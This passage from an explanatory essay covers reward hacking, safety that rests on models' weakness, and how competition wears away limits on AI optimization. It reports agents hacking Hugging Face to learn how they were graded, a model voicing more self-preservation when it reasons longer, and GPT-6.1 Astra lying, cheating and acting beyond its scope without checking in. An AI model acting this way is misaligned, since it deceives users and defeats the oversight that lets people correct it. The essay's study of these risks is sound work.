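Their tasks also had clear right answers, so the training objective closely matched what the designers wanted. The researchers worry that where the objective is badly specified, its flaws will come to cause most failures as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. They conclude that research on reward hacking has become relatively more important.

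A high error-incoherence score also doesn't mean that a failure was aimless. The measure compares separate runs, so an agent whose only kind of failure is crashing the market on one day in 10,000 would score 99.99%. On that day, the agent might still place its bet, make ten carefully timed sales and collect its profit.

Some real failures do look directed at a goal. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. One incident can't establish how common such behaviour is, but a hack like this takes many steps towards a single end, and random slips evidently didn't prevent it.

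### When more thinking makes a model worse

Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked specifically for tasks where this happens. In one, a model was told it had an apple and an orange, read up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then had to say how many fruits it had, which was always two.

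Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In their recorded reasoning, the models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions, apparently to use everything in the question.

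In another task, models had to predict grades from information that included misleading features. Extended reasoning led several of them to shift from sensible assumptions to features that only looked relevant. Giving them a few examples with the right answers largely corrected this. The error closely resembles overfitting in a statistical model, since more computation gave the models more ways to find a pattern that wasn't there.

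The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic problems as they reasoned for longer, so these results don't mean that models generally do better with less thought. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that extra computation while answering can substantially improve reasoning and sometimes lets a small model beat a much larger one. A cap on reasoning would help with the fruit question but could prevent a model from completing a difficult proof.

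In answers to safety questions, Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, although other models showed different patterns. Hägele and colleagues found that the same model gave a different response to a question about disconnection in nearly every run. Both findings can be true if longer reasoning moves the average answer towards self-preservation and also makes the answers vary more. That variation would offer little protection, because a wider spread around a worse average makes extreme answers more likely. Limiting reasoning might therefore make some models safer, but developers would have to test each one, and questionnaire answers may not predict what an agent does.

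### Safe because it is not capable enough

Judgments about the risk of real systems already depend in large part on their lack of capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Its first supporting claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed).

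Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this rating for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

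Safety of this kind expires when the models improve. The chance of a disaster is roughly

P(the agent attempts it) × P(the attempt succeeds)

Suppose a model would attempt something catastrophic in 1% of its opportunities and would succeed in one attempt in 1,000. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 100,000 per opportunity. If a later model is just as inclined to try but succeeds half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 200, which is 500 times as high. Weakness reduces only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Better alignment would reduce the chance that the model makes an attempt, and a quantilizer's cap would also limit that chance if people rarely attempt such things.

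*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, Anthropic's rating was "low". The change is only suggestive because the two reports don't share a numerical scale, but it is what one would expect if the models' safety comes from their weakness.

How long weakness can protect people depends on how fast models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At double the speed, a gap in capability that would have taken a year to close takes six months. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, although Anthropic redacted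 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

It is also hard to tell when the protection has run out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates of the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 1.2 doublings. If the length doubles every four months, a model could cross a danger threshold almost five months earlier or later than the best estimate.

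Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic listed sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

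A model's weakness still has some value because it gives people time to study its aims while its attempts at harm mostly fail. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Without better evidence about a model's aims, developers who rely on its weakness may not learn that it is no longer weak until an attempt at harm succeeds.

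### How to tell error from restraint

An experiment could compare the different sources of protection by giving agents an objective with a known flaw, such as the self-written tests in the MONA coding task. Researchers would make one group of agents prone to random mistakes, give a second group a human-like bias, use a smaller model for a third, and turn a fourth into quantilizers. They would adjust the settings until all four groups did honest work equally well, then count how often each exploited the flaw. If mistakes are enough to protect people, the error-prone agents should exploit it no more often than the quantilizers.

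The researchers would then repeat the comparison with a more capable model, keeping the slip rate, the bias and the quantilizer's q the same. If exploitation rose sharply in every group except the quantilizers, that would favour deliberate restraint. If the quantilizers also exploited much more, the researchers would first check their base distribution, since the more capable model might produce the exploit far more often before any selection.

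Repeating Hägele's measurements with flawed objectives and several generations of models would make them more informative about reward hacking. If the team's worry is right, failures should grow more alike as models improve, with most runs finding the same few exploits. If failures stayed varied, that would strengthen the case for expecting accidents. Researchers could also test whether an agent in a single failed run was pursuing a wrong goal by blocking its route partway through. An agent with a wrong goal should look for another way to reach it, while one that had merely slipped should have no particular tendency to return to its earlier course.

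## Whether limits survive the demand for capability

A quantilizer's cap can keep working as models improve, but only while developers leave it in place. Developers face capability pressure because customers want systems that get more done with less supervision, and rival companies compete to supply them.

### The expected price

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't expect satisficers or quantilizers to improve safety enough to justify the lost capability, because limiting the amount of search "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". For example, a quantilizer that rarely picks the most extreme trading plan will also rarely pick the best way to fix a bug, even when that fix is harmless.

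They are less critical of other limits. The purest ways to limit certainty would also greatly reduce performance, but they think designers may be able to shrink that loss considerably and keep the safety benefits. A short planning horizon does little harm to performance on short tasks, and an overseer's approval can restore some of the long-term planning that a crude short-horizon design would lose.

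These are expectations, since most of the methods had not been tried in frontier systems. Shah and colleagues call for experiments to test whether limited agents can be made competitive.

The cost of a limit also depends on whose losses are counted, and owners are most tempted to remove a limit when other people bear the harm. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 earns $5,015 a day on average and a maximizer earns $20,000, so to an owner who looks only at the account, the limit appears to cost almost $15,000 a day. But the maximizer earns its $20,000 by doing $1 million of damage to other people.

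### From tools to agents

In an older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that very capable AI won't remain a tool, because agents that act for themselves will be both more profitable and more intelligent. A tool AI works out an answer and leaves any action to people, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Some researchers had hoped that very capable AI could stay in this form.

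The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the slower parts take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even infinitely fast software can't make the whole system more than twice as fast.

The law also implies that a human check of fixed length takes up a larger share of the total time as models get faster. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a job and a person then spends an hour checking it. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If a new model does its part ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours with the check and 0.9 hours without it, so dropping the check more than doubles the speed.

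People who check an agent's decisions may also come to do more harm than good. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But winning at chess has an exact definition, so a program's score captures everything the players care about. When an agent optimizes a flawed proxy, a human checker can notice harm that the proxy doesn't measure, even if she is worse than the agent at raising the proxy score.

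Branwen also argues that acting makes a system smarter, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. He adds that, given enough data, an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can learn to only give advice when acting doesn't help. By the same reasoning, an unrestricted agent could always copy a quantilizer or a short-horizon agent. However, this shows only that the unrestricted agent will score at least as well on its own objective. For example, the trading maximizer could copy the quantilizer and earn $5,015 a day, but its objective gives it no reason to.

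Armstrong makes a related argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources she controls. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Part of Branwen's prediction has come true. As *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out, AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. Branwen allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

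### How limits wear away

When developers change how they train or use a model to get better results, they can also weaken something that was limiting optimization. They rarely announce such a change as the removal of a safety limit. The table lists four examples.

| Change | Limit it weakens | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Training without a KL penalty | Distance from the original model | Freedom to learn new ways of reasoning |
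| Rewarding long tasks by their final result | Planning horizon | Agents that can finish long jobs |
| More computation at run time | Amount of search | More problems solved by the same model |
| Fewer human check-ins | Deference | Speed and lower staff costs |

### Training without a KL penalty

Developers have often trained language models to maximize reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training models to reason, leaves out this penalty. Its stated reason is that a model learning to reason at length can move far from the original, so "this restriction is not necessary".

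A simple case shows how much the penalty can limit capability. DAPO gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(2/β), or about 55 if β is 0.5. A model that originally solves a problem 10% of the time could then reach 86%, but one that solves it once in 1,000 attempts could reach only 5%. Without the penalty, both could in principle reach 100%. The penalty therefore lowers achievable accuracy most on the hardest problems, which are the ones developers most want to solve. A much smaller β would avoid nearly all of this loss, but it would also barely restrain the model.

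DAPO also changes the proxy, checking each answer against the known solution because learned reward models tend to be vulnerable to reward hacking. A more accurate proxy is safer to optimize hard, so dropping the penalty is reasonable for mathematics problems. Dropping it is riskier for a coding agent that can influence its own tests, since the agent can pass an exact check without doing the job.

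The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO scored 50 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DAPO beat methods such as GRPO, which it extends, while using half as many training steps. But DAPO also changed how training selects problems and handles long answers, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from dropping GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model.

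One restraint remains in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which uses DAPO as its default method. Within one round, the training objective gives no extra reward for raising a word's probability by more than 28% or lowering it by more than 20%. But each round starts from the latest model, not the original. Twenty increases of 28% multiply a probability by about 139, which would take a word from 0.1% to 14%. The rule limits the change in each round but not the total change, much like a quantilizer that chooses its actions one hour at a time.

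Other researchers have adopted the change. *UloRL* (2025) drops the penalty when training models to produce very long outputs, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes it as acceptable for a model to move away from its initial version during reasoning training. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes methods that keep a KL penalty, including REINFORCE++ and the one used by the team behind the Kimi models.

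Dropping the KL penalty may reduce safety only slightly, because Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked no better than stopping training early. DAPO and its successors are good evidence that developers will drop a limit they think hurts performance, but weaker evidence that developers would drop one that was visibly preventing harm.

### Longer tasks and more computation

Training on longer tasks weakens the limit on planning horizons, because a reward for the final result can also reinforce the early steps of a cheat that takes many steps. Judging each step separately would avoid this but takes more work. For a task with 1,000 steps, reviewing each step for a minute would take almost 17 hours, while an automated test of the finished program might take a few minutes. AI overseers would save human time, but people would still have to find out whether they could be trusted.

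DAPO keeps one limit on length by gradually reducing the reward for answers that run past a set maximum. This replaces cutting those answers off and marking them wrong, which would punish some sound reasoning for being long. The limit has survived because it improves training, which suggests that a safety limit that also improved training would be easy to keep.

Using more computation at run time can weaken limits on search without any retraining. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and an automatic checker recognizes right answers. With twenty attempts, the chance of at least one right answer rises to 88%. If 1% of attempts contain a trick that fools the checker, the chance of at least one such trick rises to 18%. The developer will see the higher success rate immediately but will find the tricks only by looking for them.

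Longer reasoning seems to have contributed a lot to recent AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, studied four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence that progress on three had sped up compared with a straight-line trend since 2023: a general capabilities index, a mathematics index and the length of task that models can complete. The group thinks reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were probably responsible. These models were also trained differently, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation at run time, but a strict cap on reasoning would probably sacrifice a lot of capability.

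Much of the heaviest computation may happen out of public view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computation as the public does. If a company used all of that computation to pick the best of 10,000 answers, the KL divergence from the model's ordinary behaviour would be about 8 nats, twice the distance at which true reward peaked in the example based on OpenAI's curve.

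### Fewer check-ins

In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected it to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability is closely related to the fault that worried OpenAI. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company found the model willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. A user can want both fewer interruptions and control, so she will be happy with a model that never asks only until it does something she would have refused.

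Training can also teach an agent to skip check-ins, even if nobody decides to remove them. Maier and colleagues argue that restrictions on a model's autonomy rule out some high-scoring behaviour, so strong optimization favours resisting the restrictions. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a job and loses 0.01 points for every minute it takes. Waiting ten minutes for a person's approval lowers its score by 0.1, so training reinforces skipping the request. The designers can prevent this by deducting more than 0.1 points for each skipped request, if they notice every one. If they notice only one in four, the penalty has to be more than 0.4 points.

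### How fast the pressure is growing

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how much developers stand to gain from pressing ahead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

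These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more work researchers would have to do to double the rate of AI progress. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to do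 four to nine times as much work. Cotra puts the current figure at about ten because new ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. At a tenfold speed-up, an hour waiting for someone's approval holds up as much work as ten hours did before.

Faster progress can make a limit more or less of a disadvantage, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose a limited model performs like an unlimited one from six months earlier. If progress doubles in speed, the limited model reaches its rival's current level in three months instead of six, so users wait less. But a limit that takes a fixed amount of time sets a developer back further. A developer that spends three months on safety tests now gives up what used to be six months of progress.

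METR's estimate measures speed, and a company could respond to it by slowing down. But competition seems to matter to Anthropic. The company told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. Outsiders therefore can't use the assessment to judge how much the company gives up for safety.

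### Companies that accepted a cost

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 and use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says that OpenAI had also recently paused development of models over similar concerns. The decision is evidence that competition does not always defeat caution, since a leading company gave up a product close to its launch.

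The delay was short, however. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some performance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test, although most customers probably don't need it to hack.

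OpenAI limited what it released and Moonshot limited what its model was trained on, but neither company limited how hard its model optimizes. A trading agent that a company decides not to sell is still a maximizer, and the company can still run it internally. An agent trained without any text about market manipulation will still look for the most profitable plan, and may work out on its own how to cause a crash.

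Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to think good training before release may not be enough. In their model, idealized alignment training guarantees that an agent's values meet some proxy condition. They identify circumstances in which developers would still deploy an agent whose values lead to catastrophe once it optimizes strongly enough. They recommend designs that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers, so some theorists still support the approach that Shah and colleagues expect to be too expensive.

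### Cheaper and narrower limits

A limit is easiest to keep when it barely reduces performance, and some limits on search may reduce it less than Shah and colleagues expect. Suppose a developer already draws 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the best. Picking at random from the best ten instead would lower the average answer from the 99.9th percentile of the model's answers to about the 99.5th. Selection could then make any rare answer at most 100 times as likely, down from 1,000 times. That looks like a good trade-off for single answers. It is less helpful for an agent that works for days, because drawing 1,000 complete attempts would be extremely expensive.

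Developers could also use limits only where the stakes are high, which would answer the objection that limits restrict everything equally. MONA gives similar advice, since it considers its method unnecessary for most systems of early 2025. If a limit reduces performance by 20% but applies to only 2% of tasks, the average loss across all tasks is 0.4%.

It is hard to know which tasks are dangerous. Even an ordinary job like trading shares can become dangerous if the agent finds a way to profit from a crash. Basing the limit on what an agent can do would probably be more reliable than basing it on how risky its task sounds. For instance, a developer could apply the limit whenever an agent can move money or change software that other people depend on. That would cover more than 2% of tasks and so sacrifice more capability, but nobody would have to predict the particular disaster.

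### Agreements among developers

Developers who want to keep a limit may still drop it if they expect their rivals to. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep a limit and 7 if both drop it, because accidents drive customers away. If only one drops it, that company earns 12 and the other earns 5. Each company earns more by dropping the limit, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both keep it than if both drop it. Shah and colleagues want broad agreement on safety standards to prevent this kind of race to the bottom.

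Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, and OpenAI has called for "pacing" AI development.

These calls have already led to a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

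Limits on optimization could depend heavily on regulators' guidance about what competitors may agree to. A shared technical standard, such as a minimum q for agents that trade shares, would restrict competition much less than an agreement to slow all development, so it might be easier to defend. Customers could still complain that the standard made the product worse. Without guidance, cautious lawyers may advise companies not to discuss either kind of agreement.

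### Laws and liability

A law could apply the same limit to every company without requiring them to agree among themselves. Jackson argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

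| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

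A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI. Any bill that hasn't passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the earlier rate, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they would have made in three years at the old rate.

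These provisions mostly concern the release of models and the pace of development, and don't limit how hard an agent may optimize. Liability could still give developers a reason to limit it. Replacing the trading maximizer with a quantilizer at q = 0.1 costs the owner $14,985 a day and prevents an average of $999,000 of damage. An owner who had to pay even 2% of the damage would therefore save money by using the quantilizer. However, a company can't pay more than it has. If the trading firm had only $10,000, it could pay at most 1% of the damage, and the maximizer would still be more profitable. Liability is therefore likely to work better for accidents that a company can afford than for catastrophes.

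### Measuring the cost

People still disagree about how much capability these limits sacrifice, partly because few have measured the loss. To test the verdict of Shah and colleagues, a developer could run a frontier agent on long tasks with and without a quantilizer, and have experts judge the results by standards not used to choose the agent's actions. An agent that loses a tenth of its proxy score but none of its value to users would be much easier to sell than the proxy score suggests.

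The effect of a KL penalty would be easier to measure. DAPO's code and data are public, so researchers could repeat the training, changing only the penalty coefficient β. They would need to record how many problems each model solved and how often it exploited a deliberately weak test. If a small penalty greatly reduced the exploits and lowered mathematics scores by only a point or two, developers would have little reason to leave it out.

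The benefit of a short horizon is harder to measure. Shah and colleagues point out that the method helps most when an overseer wouldn't notice the problem, so convincing evidence that it has helped is hard to collect. But any loss of performance shows up on ordinary tasks, and developers could measure that first. If the loss were small, they could adopt the method as a precaution without waiting for proof of the benefit.

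Companies could record how long each check-in takes and how often the reviewer changes the agent's decision. If a reviewer needs five minutes per check-in and overrules the agent once in 200 cases, each correction takes almost 17 hours of review. That is too much time to spend on the wording of emails, but it is well worth spending if one of the corrections stops a market crash.

It would also help to measure all these sacrifices in the same unit, such as months of progress. A limited agent that performs like an unlimited one from two months earlier sets a developer back two months, which the developer could compare with a two-month delay for testing. Companies could also publish the share of their computing power that goes to safety, which Anthropic's abandoned check would have examined. This wouldn't reveal how they train their models.
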